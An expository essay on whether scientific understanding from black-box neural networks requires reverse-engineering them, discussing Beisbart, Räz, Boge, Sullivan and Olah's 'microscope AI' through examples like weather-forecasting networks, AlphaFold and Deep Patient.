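# Scientific Understanding and Black-Box Models: Reverse-Engineering or Scaled Reinforcement Learning

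## What counts as understanding, and what makes a model a black box

A black-box model, also called an opaque model, is one whose outputs people can observe without being able to follow how it produces them. Many of the most accurate models in science are now large neural networks of this kind, which researchers fit to data instead of deriving from a theory. They predict the folded shapes of proteins, next week's weather and winning moves in board games. Scientists and philosophers disagree about what this success means for science. Some hold that science needs people to reverse-engineer the models and find out what they have learned. Others hold that a model can help to explain the world even if its inner workings remain unknown. Some researchers expect systems that learn by trial and error in large simulations to advance science whether or not anyone understands them. All sides use the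 word "understanding", often with different meanings.

A simple case is the weather-forecasting network that Weyn (2021) described in *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models*. It forecasts six quantities over the whole globe, including the temperature two metres above the ground and the total water vapour in the column of air above each point. It received past weather records, a map of land and sea, the height of the terrain and the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, but no equations of air flow. It gave a reasonable forecast of Hurricane Irma four and a half days ahead, and when it ran freely for a simulated year, tropical cyclones formed spontaneously in its maps. The philosopher Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, finds it astonishing that almost no scientific knowledge about the weather went into building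 the network.

A human forecaster who can explain why a hurricane like Irma grew strong may still be very bad at predicting, without a computer, where the storm will be on Sunday. The explanation is that warm sea water supplied the storm with vapour, the vapour released heat as it condensed, and winds that changed little with height left the rising air undisturbed.

Weyn's network came close to the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) only over land and four to six weeks ahead; at shorter range ECMWF did better. ECMWF has run a network of its own since February 2025, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it beats the centre's physics-based model at most time ranges and for most quantities. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that ECMWF added a version in July 2025 that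 issues 51 forecasts at a time to show the spread of likely outcomes. Such networks also draw on some meteorology. Weyn added water vapour to the list of quantities because it helps to characterise tropical storms. And most global weather networks train on "analyses", as *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) notes. These are gridded estimates of the state of the atmosphere, which weather services produce by combining observations with a physics-based model, so some physics reaches the network through its data, along with any biases in the analyses.

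### Networks, training and reward

A neural network is a long formula made of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and one more adjustable number, applies a simple rule to the sum (a common one turns negative values into zero) and passes the result on. The first layer holds the input and the last gives the prediction. The layers between are called hidden layers, and a deep network has many. The weights and the added numbers are the network's parameters.

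A network small enough to write out has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, then h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output y is 1. If both inputs are 1, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 0. If both are 0, then h₁, h₂ and y are all 0. The network therefore outputs 1 only when exactly one input is on. The values of h₁ and h₂ are its internal activations, which depend on the input, whereas its parameters stay fixed after training. The activations are easy to interpret here because h₁ is the number of inputs that are on and h₂ is 1 only when both are.

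Weyn's network has about 2.7 million parameters, and nobody can read it in this way. Even having the full list of parameters would not help much. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, explain that scientists cannot easily match the neurons' activity to features they recognise in the data because so many neurons interact.

Training sets a model's parameters. Räz (2024) describes the most common form, supervised learning, in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. Researchers collect pairs of inputs and correct outputs, choose a measure of error (the "loss"), and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the parameters until the error on those pairs is as small as the procedure can get it. They hold back some of the pairs to test whether the model generalises, meaning that it does well on cases outside its training set. For Weyn's network, the input was the weather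 at two moments six hours apart, and the correct output was the recorded weather that followed. The error was the average squared difference between forecast and record over 24 hours, and training took six to eight days.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, usually called an agent, without giving it the correct answers. The agent tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and changes its behaviour to obtain more reward in future. In a board game the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no indication of which of the game's eighty moves were good. An agent may need millions of attempts, most of them bad, so researchers usually have it practise in a simulator, a program that computes the consequences of its actions. A program that follows the rules of a board game simulates it perfectly. For a robot or a chemical reaction, someone has to build the relevant physics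 into the program, and what the agent learns depends on how good that physics is. Weyn's network learned only from records, without a reward or a simulator.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

People who ask whether a neural network brings understanding may be asking whether people understand the model, whether they understand the world through it, or whether the model itself understands anything.

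Räz distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model by what needs explaining. People who want to understand a model want an explanation of the trained network, the function it computes, or the procedure that trained it. People who want to understand something with a model want an explanation of the data or the system in the world that the data came from, and the model supplies part of that explanation. Philosophers call that system the target phenomenon.

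Someone might understand a model without understanding the phenomenon it models, or the reverse. An engineer could find out which neurons in a weather network respond to low pressure and learn nothing about hurricanes. Whether a model nobody understands can help people understand a phenomenon is more contentious. Beisbart and Räz explain why many people doubt this: a network may tell a doctor whether a tumour is cancerous, but if nobody understands the network, it is hard to see how it improves anyone's scientific understanding of tumours. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that opacity is much less of an obstacle than this suggests.

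Beisbart sets aside whether the model itself understands. He treats networks as tools and asks what their users gain from them. Other philosophers have proposed conditions under which a machine could count as having practical understanding, meaning roughly that it can do the right things with a subject. Even if a weather network met those conditions, it would still be an open question whether any meteorologist had learned why storms form.

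### Five conditions for understanding why

Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is the case, for instance why Hurricane Irma grew strong. Philosophers distinguish it from objectual understanding, which is a grasp of how the parts of a subject are related. A person can have some objectual understanding without any explanation. Someone who knows that low pressure, high humidity and strong wind occur together has a little objectual understanding of storms.

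Beisbart condenses what several rival accounts of explanatory understanding share into five conditions, modeled on the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The person must have an explanation, the explanation must be correct, and the person must accept it, be able to reason with it, and be justified in accepting it. He then tests these conditions on what he calls the simple setting, in which a scientist has trained a network, can interpret its inputs and outputs, and obtains a prediction, but knows little about what happens in between.

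For Beisbart, an **explanation** is an argument that leads to a statement of what happened and contains something explanatory: a law of nature, a cause, a mechanism, or a pattern of reasoning that also covers many other phenomena. It must leave out anything irrelevant. One can write a weather network's forecast as an argument: the atmosphere was in a certain state at noon; later states depend on earlier ones as the network's function *f* specifies; so the atmosphere will be in a certain state at six. But the premise about *f* contains no law or cause. It might be possible to break it down into premises that do, but a scientist who has only trained and run the network cannot tell.

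A physics-based weather model also turns an earlier state into a later one, but its premises include the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids, because its programmers put them there. Beisbart grants that someone who merely runs such a simulation may understand no more than the network's user does. But the simulation's builders needed substantial knowledge of the atmosphere, usually including its laws or causes, while people can train a network in fields where they have hardly any explanatory knowledge.

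He also criticizes the form of the output. A network like Weyn's produces grids of numbers in which a storm is a pattern, and most of the numbers have nothing to do with the storm. His example is a thunderstorm, which doesn't suit Weyn's network well, since its grid points lie about 155 kilometres apart at the equator and it does not forecast rain. Hurricane Irma is a better example, and his point still holds, because a global forecast that includes the hurricane also includes the temperature in Siberia.

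**Correctness.** Beisbart allows explanations to simplify and idealise heavily. He leaves open how close to the truth they must come, because philosophers still disagree about this, and excludes only those that are false or at odds with the data in every respect. Users can check a network's predictions, and a good record is evidence that *f* maps earlier weather to later weather roughly as the atmosphere does. It is weaker evidence that the network represents the right causes, because a model with a narrow range of use may predict well by relying on correlations. Strictly speaking, a single bad forecast also refutes the premise that *f* gets the weather right, but Beisbart disregards such failures to see how far the case for networks can be taken.

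**Acceptance.** The forecaster believes that warm water fed the storm. The network's user has no such explanation to believe, but she can accept that the network contains the right one, whatever it may be. Beisbart compares this to trusting that a friend knows where the party is when you don't know yourself, and he counts it as acceptance only in a weakened sense.

**The ability to reason with it** is the condition that philosophers have studied most. Henk de Regt holds that a phenomenon is understood if it has an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to a scientist who can see what follows from it without exact calculation. The forecaster's account of hurricanes meets this test, because one can see without a computer that the storm would have been weaker over cooler water.

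The philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding why an event happened requires a correct belief about what explains it, together with six abilities. A person who understands can follow the explanation when somebody else gives it, and can give it in their own words. They can infer the event from the explanation, and can infer what would have happened if the explaining facts had been slightly different. They can also name the right explanation for the event, and the right one for a slightly different event.

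A user might try to acquire these abilities through the network itself. She could lower the air temperature over the Atlantic in the input, run the forecast again and see how the storm changes. Beisbart replies, first, that the ability then belongs to the person and the computer together, when the question was about the person, and second, that her inference does not rest on any explanation she holds. The first reply seems less convincing, since scientists do much of their ordinary reasoning with software. The second also applies to a user who has run the network so often that she can guess its forecasts. Beisbart credits her with some objectual understanding of the weather but denies that she understands why any particular storm happened. Even if she had the explanation, she might not be able to use it, because an explanation spread over an enormous number of parameters is probably too complicated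 for anyone to think with.

Beisbart adds a plausible further requirement for understanding, that the user be justified in thinking the explanation is right. Neither de Regt nor Hills asks for this, and Hills says outright that one can understand why something happened without *knowing* that the explanation is right. Readers who side with Hills can drop the requirement without much effect on Beisbart's argument, which depends on the lack of a stated explanation. He thinks predictive success alone could justify a user in thinking that a network contains the right explanation if the network predicted correctly over an extremely broad range of cases, because it would then be hard to believe that it was not tracking laws, causes or a mechanism. He has no objection to this reasoning in principle, but he thinks the range of today's networks is too narrow for it. He concludes that in the simple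 setting the user typically does not understand why the predicted event occurs.

The five conditions deliberately leave out the feeling of having understood. Philosophers of science used to neglect understanding partly because they thought it was subjective. Carl Hempel, who wrote the most influential theory of explanation in the twentieth century, treated it as a psychological by-product. J. D. Trout described "a special kind of intellectual satisfaction" that goes with accepting an explanation, but warned that people have felt the same satisfaction with explanations that, by present standards, explain very little. Overconfidence strengthens the feeling, and so does hindsight, which makes an outcome seem obvious once people know it. A viewer who watches a network's map turn into a convincing hurricane may feel that they understand the storm, and so may a forecaster whose account of it is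 wrong. The conditions about correctness and ability are meant to rule out both cases.

Philosophers and statisticians disagreed about how prediction relates to explanation long before deep learning. According to Hempel's symmetry thesis, explanations and predictions are the same kind of argument and differ only in whether they are given after the event or before it. On this view, anyone who can explain a storm could have predicted it, and anyone who can properly predict it can explain it. The standard counterexample is a falling barometer, which lets one predict a storm but does not explain it. Michael Scriven objected in 1962 that a prediction only describes a future event, while an explanation has to do more. Beisbart accepts that an explanation should let one predict the event, or at least how likely it was, but not that a prediction must explain anything. Statisticians had a similar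 dispute. In 2001 Leo Breiman described two cultures in statistics, one that starts from an assumed model of how nature produced the data and one that treats the process as unknown and judges an algorithm by how well it predicts. He thought his colleagues were far too committed to assumed models, and deep learning has since given the predictive culture most of its famous results.

### Two kinds of opacity

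A model that people cannot follow is usually called opaque. The usual definition of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters for judging its results. Computer processes are opaque mainly because they have too many steps for a human to follow in a reasonable time. Beisbart and Räz apply this to deep networks, since training a network and running it both involve far too many steps to follow.

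By this definition, ECMWF's physics-based model is also a black box, because nobody can trace its computations by hand. But its builders know which laws are in it, so Beisbart concludes that opacity in Humphreys's sense cannot be what stops people from using a network to understand the weather. They lack a description of what the network does with its inputs, in terms of temperature, pressure, vapour and other properties of the weather.

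Florian Boge, a philosopher who works on machine learning in physics, separates these two kinds of ignorance. People may not know *how* a network arrives at its results, and they may not know *what* it has learned, meaning which features of the data its success depends on. For Weyn's network, the "how" is the 2.7 million parameters and the way training set them. The "what" would be, for example, whether the forecast of Irma depended on vapour over warm water or on a pressure pattern over the Atlantic that often precedes such a track.

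Boge argues that the "how" and the "what" are separate problems because researchers can study one without the other. They can measure how much information the hidden layers carry about inputs and outputs as training goes on. This works even with artificial data that has no scientific meaning, and the results bear only on the "how". Or they can remove the information about one physical quantity, such as a particle's mass, from the data and see whether the network can still tell signal from background. If it can't, it was relying on the mass, and researchers can learn this without looking inside the network. Boge thinks that only machine learning has the problem of the "what", because a simulation's human-written code contains all the reasons why its starting values matter.

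*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses a similar pair of terms. "Interpretability" means a grasp of a model's structure, and "explainability" means the ability to connect that structure with existing knowledge of the subject. Explainability requires at least some interpretability, because a researcher has to pick out a part of the model before saying what it corresponds to. A model can be interpretable without being explainable, as when a researcher can inspect the filters an image network has learned but finds no physical meaning in them. Other writers use "interpretability" more loosely, commonly to cover both how a trained model works and what it has learned.

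Gambhir and colleagues, Boge, and Beisbart disagree about how fundamentally a neural network differs from an ordinary scientific model. Gambhir and colleagues take as an axiom that the only difference is size. In their view, Newton's law of gravity is a function with a parameter that physicists fitted to measurements, and a neural network is a fitted function with many more parameters. Boge thinks the two differ in kind, because the symbols in Newton's law stand for masses and distances, whereas a network's parameters are numbers that an algorithm adjusts. Only the network's inputs and outputs have a meaning, which people gave them in advance. Beisbart takes an intermediate position. He agrees that the parameters are most easily described as properties of neurons, but allows that they may carry explanatory information that nobody has yet extracted.

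The two-neuron network above gives some support to Gambhir and colleagues, because one can discover that h₁ counts and h₂ detects a pair without having to assign them meanings. It also partly supports Boge, because the discovery depends on knowing beforehand that 1 means "on". Whether people can find such readings in a network with millions or billions of parameters is an empirical question. Reverse-engineering is the attempt to work out from a trained network's internal activity which quantities and procedures it uses, and it depends on such readings existing.

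## The case that science needs to reverse-engineer its models

CASP is a blind competition in predicting the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a program places correctly. Through the 2010s, the winners typically scored between 30 and 50. In 2020, DeepMind's network AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in the hardest category. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *How is AI impacting science?* that a model with 93 million learned parameters is not a theory or an explanation in the conventional sense, and asks whether it could help people find one.

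Those who expect reverse-engineering to help argue that if a network predicts what no theory predicts, it has probably picked up structure in the world that nobody has described. They add that people cannot teach that structure, criticise it or apply it to another problem as long as it exists only as millions of parameters, so science gains it only if someone extracts it.

AlphaFold 2 has plausibly picked up real structure. Nielsen cites a test on OpenFold, an open-source near-copy. Its makers removed 95% of the known classes of protein topology from the training data and retrained the network from scratch. It still did about as well as the first AlphaFold, which would have led the field a couple of years earlier. A network that merely looked up similar shapes should have done much worse. But a network like AlphaFold 2 may have learned many small regularities and no general law. Another network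 learned to predict simulated planetary orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity.

In a 2026 conversation with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Nielsen described three ways to regard AlphaFold. A traditionalist would call it a useful model that explains nothing. A second view is that it contains "lots of little explanations" that researchers can extract. A third is that the model is itself a new kind of explanation, which people cannot read but can merge, distil and manipulate by computer, much as physicists now handle equations a hundred pages long. The case for reverse-engineering depends on the second view.

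Much interpretability research aims to make AI systems safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a way to learn from a model as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats what researchers extract this way as a hypothesis about the outside world. They still need new data or experiments to find out whether it holds outside the network.

### Compression

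In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse, a brief spike in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Their main equation is:

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current from outside. The other three terms are the currents carried by sodium, by potassium and by a small leak, and each g and E is a constant. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and set how easily sodium and potassium pass through the membrane. Each changes at a rate that depends on V. When V rises, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises V further. The rise in V also makes h fall and n rise, but more slowly. These changes shut off the sodium current, let potassium flow out and bring V back down.

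The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* uses this account, with its four variables V, m, h and n, as an example of compression, a short description that covers many observations. A student can learn the account in a lecture and work through the spike in her head. Short theories can also be applied to other problems. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. Neuroscientists extended the idea to other senses, and it inspired the convolutional networks that computers use to recognise images.

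The argument from compression is that people can reason only with what they can hold in mind, and nobody can hold a large network in mind. Someone therefore has to turn what the network has learned into something much shorter before people can reason with it or use it in another field. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) goes further and defines explanation as finding the smallest collection of reusable mechanisms that accounts for the largest collection of observations.

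A new theory's brevity can be hard to recognise, though. Patel notes that Copernicus's sun-centred system was less accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one and had more epicycles, the circles upon circles astronomers used to describe planetary motion. Its advantage became clear only later, when Newton's single law of gravitation covered the planets, falling objects and the tides.

### Reliability

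In 1849 William Farr found that cholera deaths in London decreased with height above the Thames, and concluded that bad air gathered in low places. The low districts were closer to the contaminated river. Djajadikerta remarks in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that an AI trained on Farr's records would have been useful for predicting which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest. But it would presumably have failed for a hilltop district that drank the same contaminated water, and testing it on similar London records would not have revealed the fault.

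Posner and colleagues consider this a general weakness of today's predictive models. These models often rely on correlations that stop holding under distribution shift, when the models are used on cases unlike those in their training data. Tests on cases similar to the training data do not reveal such correlations, so people can know in advance where a model will fail only if they know what it relies on.

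Drug companies have a practical interest in understanding their models. In IBM's *AI starts to explain itself in drug discovery labs*, Onkar Singh Gujral, who led an MIT study of a protein network, says that explaining how such models work internally would build trust in them, especially for choosing drug targets. Michal Rosen-Zvi of IBM adds that transparency makes it easier to catch predictions that come from flawed data. IBM is not neutral, since it publishes biomedical models itself, but Rosen-Zvi also concedes that models designed to be interpretable are often less powerful.

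The word "only" in the argument is too strong. Researchers can also test a network from outside, by removing a quantity from its data, as in Boge's particle-physics example, or by retraining it on a restricted set, as OpenFold's developers did. Both tests require someone to guess what to remove, and Farr would not have thought to remove the water.

### Justification

Suppose a network predicts that a protein has a pocket where a drug could bind, and a biologist wants to base a theory of a disease on that pocket. Her theory can be no more reliable than the prediction. If she does not know what the prediction is based on, she cannot tell whether it is wrong, so she should not build on it. Biologists seem to follow a milder version of this rule. Nielsen reports hearing from several that no one would take an AlphaFold prediction as true on its own, though it can save months of work.

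This is the weakest of the arguments, because a good track record is also a reason to believe a model's predictions. Nielsen cites a 2022 comparison of 904 human proteins which concluded that AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard laboratory method. Laboratory structures also rely heavily on theory. Crystallographers typically start from a guessed structure and fit it to their X-ray data, and some have taken the guess from AlphaFold. They can then check the prediction against the data without knowing how the network arrived at it. The argument is stronger when a biologist wants a theory of why proteins fold as they do, since a list of correct shapes doesn't explain them.

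### New questions

By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had discovered several separate laws of electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell replaced them with a single theory, which physicists now write as four equations. In this theory, a changing magnetic field produces an electric field and a changing electric field produces a magnetic one, so the two can sustain each other and travel through empty space as a wave. The equations allow waves of any frequency, including low-frequency waves that nobody had yet detected and that later became the basis of radio. Djajadikerta argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted the same results perfectly but would never have found radio.

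He reasons that a new theory has consequences far from the observations that prompted it, and that people discover them by working with its concepts. A fitted model answers only the kind of question its inputs and outputs were chosen for, so making its answers more accurate does not lead to new kinds of question. In a similar example from farming, he says an AI trained on centuries of breeders' records could have predicted the size and colour of offspring, but would not have discovered the gene, and genetic engineering would not have followed.

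Nobody has run the radio experiment, and the result might depend on the data. If the measurements had included rapidly changing fields, a network that ran freely might have produced waves, as Weyn's weather network produced cyclones. Someone would still have had to notice the waves and ask how they could be used.

It is also unclear whether examining the network's internals would help. Djajadikerta grants that trained networks may already contain patterns that point beyond current theories. Patel imagines a network trained on the astronomical observations available in 1500 and worries that interpretability would only find more epicycles. Nielsen replies that researchers could keep demanding simpler versions of what the model had learned. Patel doubts that this would be enough, because the sun-centred system did not at first fit the observations any better. Nielsen's own example of Einstein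 supports Patel. Einstein saw that he needed a new theory of gravity because gravity acts instantly at a distance in Newton's theory, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. He found this conflict by comparing two theories, and a network fitted to planetary positions contains no such conflict.

### Fields that may have no short laws

In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, the economist Noah Smith challenges the argument from compression. Human science, he writes, reduces phenomena to formulas that are easy to communicate and use, but some regularities in nature need not have such a formula. Engineers built programs that use language fluently without writing down simple laws of language. If biology and materials science contain patterns that no simple formula captures, Smith expects AI to find and apply them, and people may be no more able to understand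 them than a dog can understand quantum mechanics. The World Economic Forum's *What does artificial intelligence mean for the future of science?* names turbulence and most of biology as fields that have resisted simple principles.

The Navier–Stokes equations that govern turbulence are short, so turbulence is a poor example. Physicists lack a short way of getting from the equations to the outcome. Biology is a better example, but biologists have long explained things by describing mechanisms, without universal laws. Posner and colleagues define a mechanism as a pair (𝒱, f), where 𝒱 is a set of entities with their properties and f is the activity through which they change. They regard a law as a mechanism of exceptionally broad scope. Hodgkin and Huxley's account applies only to cells that produce electrical impulses, but it is short enough to learn. Posner and colleagues also cite Herbert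 Simon's observation that complex systems often consist of parts that interact only weakly, so people can study them one part at a time.

In some fields, the patterns may not break down into parts. Reverse-engineering would then yield nothing people could use, and Smith would be right about those fields. But it is hard to know in advance which fields they are. Electricity and magnetism also looked like a collection of unrelated rules until Maxwell unified them.

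### Using what nobody understands

Doctors have prescribed metformin for type 2 diabetes since the 1950s, and researchers still disagree about how it lowers blood sugar. If medicine can manage without an explanation, perhaps the users of a neural network can too. The oncologist Vinay Prasad makes this point in *Terrence Tao does not understand cancer medicine*, a reply to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had argued that patients would want to know that a human expert understood a cancer cure devised by AI. Prasad says every patient would take a drug that had passed a phase 3 trial, a large final-stage test, whether or not anyone knew how it worked. Doctors still debate how docetaxel works against prostate cancer, and no one knows how the anaesthetic sevoflurane makes people unconscious.

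Prasad is right that a trial can show that a drug works without showing how, which counts against any claim that people must understand something before relying on it. This is a weaker objection to the arguments about reliability and new questions. Prasad says that no theory explains where the cancer drug ibrutinib works and where it doesn't, so doctors have to find out by trial. He also says that patients will want a drug that lacks phase 3 data for their tumour if it has worked against another tumour and has a compelling mechanism of action. The mechanism gives them a reason to expect the drug to work beyond the cases already tested.

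The computer scientist Yann LeCun is relaxed about AI research proceeding without overall understanding. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that he regards this as an adolescent phase of a kind that many fields have gone through. That is encouraging about the long run, but researchers still have to do the work of understanding their models to end the phase.

### Which arguments require looking inside

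The arguments from compression and new questions are reasons to want a theory, but the theory need not come from reverse-engineering a model. Hodgkin, Huxley and Maxwell developed theirs without a neural network to study. Computers can also search for explicit theories directly. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes BACON, an early program that looked for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities and rediscovered forms of well-known laws. He also describes Adam, a robot that represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logic, ran experiments to choose between them and revised their probabilities. A newer program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 test equations drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Djajadikerta cautions that such programs work on clean data with variables people chose beforehand, and have not yet been shown to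 find an unknown equation.

Posner and colleagues propose designing and training networks in ways that encourage them to represent reusable mechanisms from the start. They argue that interpretability research interprets the model rather than the world, and that nobody can extract an explanatory structure that training never put there.

Researchers do have to study a particular model to judge its reliability. A correct theory of cholera would not by itself show what a network trained on Farr's records relied on. Researchers can learn some of this from outside, by changing the inputs or the training data, but they have to look inside when they do not know what to change. They can justify a model's prediction by inspecting the model, confirming the prediction in an experiment, or deriving the same result from an independent theory.

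The case that science needs reverse-engineering in particular therefore depends mainly on the argument about reliability, or on the claim that some networks contain structure no other method has found. If a network does contain such structure, looking inside it may be the quickest way to a short theory, or the only way.

### Microscope AI

Chris Olah has built a proposal on that claim. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, credits him as one of the first people to try to work out systematically what happens inside the black box. Evan Hubinger described the proposal, under the name "microscope AI", in his 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah commented that the post was a pretty accurate description of his views, that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

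In the microscope approach that Olah describes, researchers would train a network to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves or through some automated procedure. They would not use reinforcement learning to train the network to act in the world, because Olah thinks such agents can go wrong in many more ways. They would also want the network's knowledge more than its predictions. Olah compares this with Google Translate, which people use for its translations. A microscope version would be an interface to all the knowledge of language in the translation network.

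Olah has also compared looking at a network's internal representations to looking through a telescope, where people learn a little about the telescope and much more about the stars. He wrote that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on. But data can leave out the cause that matters. Even a full understanding of Farr's records, for example, would not have revealed the bacterium.

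Olah is unusually optimistic that people can understand a whole network. He thinks they could translate one into readable code that described it faithfully, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Nobody can hold a program that long in mind, so people would still have to do most of the work of compressing it into something they could understand. Olah also expects networks to form clearer concepts as they improve, up to about human level, and after that to form concepts that are clear but increasingly alien. He thinks people could learn these with growing effort and would find them extremely useful.

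Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, and he puts more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking models for faults before release. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan pointed out that go offers a test of the microscope idea. Players had free access to programs stronger than AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players, and had changed their views of many corner sequences by watching the programs' moves. But as far as Filan knew, no one had yet learned anything new about go by looking inside the programs, and he could not tell whether this was for lack of trying.

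## The case that an opaque model can explain without being understood

Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that a network can explain part of the world while its workings stay hidden. If so, nobody needs to look inside the network. Many philosophers of science think that simple, idealised models give the most understanding, because people can follow them and see which factors make a difference. On that view, scientists who turn to deep networks are giving up understanding for accuracy. Sullivan replies that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, not opacity or complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting what a model picks out to what operates in the target phenomenon.

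### Steps that do not matter

Sullivan first considers a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 7, written 7!, is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. A recursive program uses the rule that 7! is 7 × 6!, that 6! is 6 × 5!, and so on, and starts multiplying only when it reaches 1. An iterative program keeps a running product, which goes through 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720 and 5,040. Both programs always give the same answer. If a climate model uses factorials, a scientist can use it to explain a climate pattern without knowing which program it contains. Sullivan calls this kind of ignorance an implementation black box. It matters only to someone with a question about the program itself, such as an engineer who wants to check the running product halfway through.

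Her main example is a model by Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of different races. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this goes on until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin with eight neighbours stays where it is when only three of them match it.

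Nobody knows in advance which coins will move, since each move changes the neighbourhood for the others. But the explanation doesn't depend on the path of any one coin, or on whether the model runs on a checkerboard or a computer.

At first, Schelling's model explained only how segregation could come about, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. Explaining why real cities are segregated also required showing that real people move for the same reason as the people in the model. Researchers did not test this until studies published in 1991 and 1992, which found some limited evidence for it. The model had not changed. If the studies had instead found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would have been just as easy to follow, but it would not have explained segregation in any real city.

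Sullivan makes an exception for models known only by their inputs and outputs. If people knew only that mixed dots went into Schelling's model and clustered dots came out, the model could hardly explain anything. She thinks neural networks are less opaque than that. Their makers choose the layers, the data and the training procedure, and can test what a trained network responds to. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most affected the output, and can reveal that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

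The comparison with Schelling is less convincing here. Someone who cannot trace a single coin still knows the rule about neighbours, which is the explanation, whereas knowing how researchers trained a network means knowing something equally true of networks for moles and for storms. Sullivan anticipates this objection, answering that Schelling's rule is general too, since it applies to any kind of clustering. But Schelling's rule describes a possible cause of segregation, while a training procedure doesn't describe a possible cause of any disease. In a later reply to critics, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan notes a related difference, which is that machine-learning models start from data, while more traditional models start from a theory or hypothesis. Schelling chose his mechanism before he moved any coins, so he knew which claim to test.

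### Three networks

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

Link uncertainty is lowest for a network that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Its developers claim it does this better than dermatologists. Doctors already decide which moles to examine further mainly by their appearance, and extensive evidence connects appearance with melanoma. Sullivan concludes that the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy and explain this to the patient. She adds that this holds only for some patients, because the training photographs showed mostly white skin.

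Deep Patient, a network built by researchers at Mount Sinai, is an intermediate case. It learned from the medical records of more than 700,000 patients, and the researchers tested its predictions for 76,214 of them on 78 medical problems. Sullivan reports a 15% gain in accuracy. The network predicted schizophrenia well, which doctors find hard, but had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests did not distinguish the patients who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The network shows that past records can be enough to predict schizophrenia, and it suggests correlations that researchers could examine in clinical trials or long-term studies, but it does not yet explain why anyone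 becomes ill.

Link uncertainty is highest for a network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, it picked out the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But they noted that the network used grooming and profile-picture conventions, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan adds that much of the evidence counts against the theory.

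The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help people understand, so Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity explains the difference. Her comparison supports the claim that links matter, but it doesn't show that opacity is unimportant, because opacity is the same in all three cases. To test whether opacity matters, she would need to compare an opaque and a transparent model of the same phenomenon, with equally good evidence for both.

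The melanoma example also depends heavily on what dermatologists already knew. A doctor could explain the biopsy without the network. Sullivan says the network might detect new visual patterns associated with disease, and that people would understand more after investigating them. But they would first have to find out what the patterns were.

### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Räz and Beisbart reply that Sullivan is right only if "understanding" means something weak. People can learn something from a network that predicts schizophrenia from old records about how the disease is related to the rest of a patient's history. But they can't learn from it why a particular patient has schizophrenia, so they lack explanatory understanding. Beisbart says people would at least need to know which parts of the patient's record led to the prediction. He also objects that Sullivan does not consider explanations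 of what actually happens, as opposed to what could happen. This is a little unfair, because she does say that Deep Patient would explain how diseases develop once researchers had established the link, although she doesn't say what that explanation would be.

Beisbart's main objection, which he makes to networks in general, is that scientists typically don't know whether a network contains an explanation. He adds that the network must also use the explanation to reach its prediction.

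Beisbart argues that low link uncertainty would not be enough for an explanation. Scientists might have strong evidence that a network tracks a correlation, like the one between barometer readings and storms, and still not be able to explain it.

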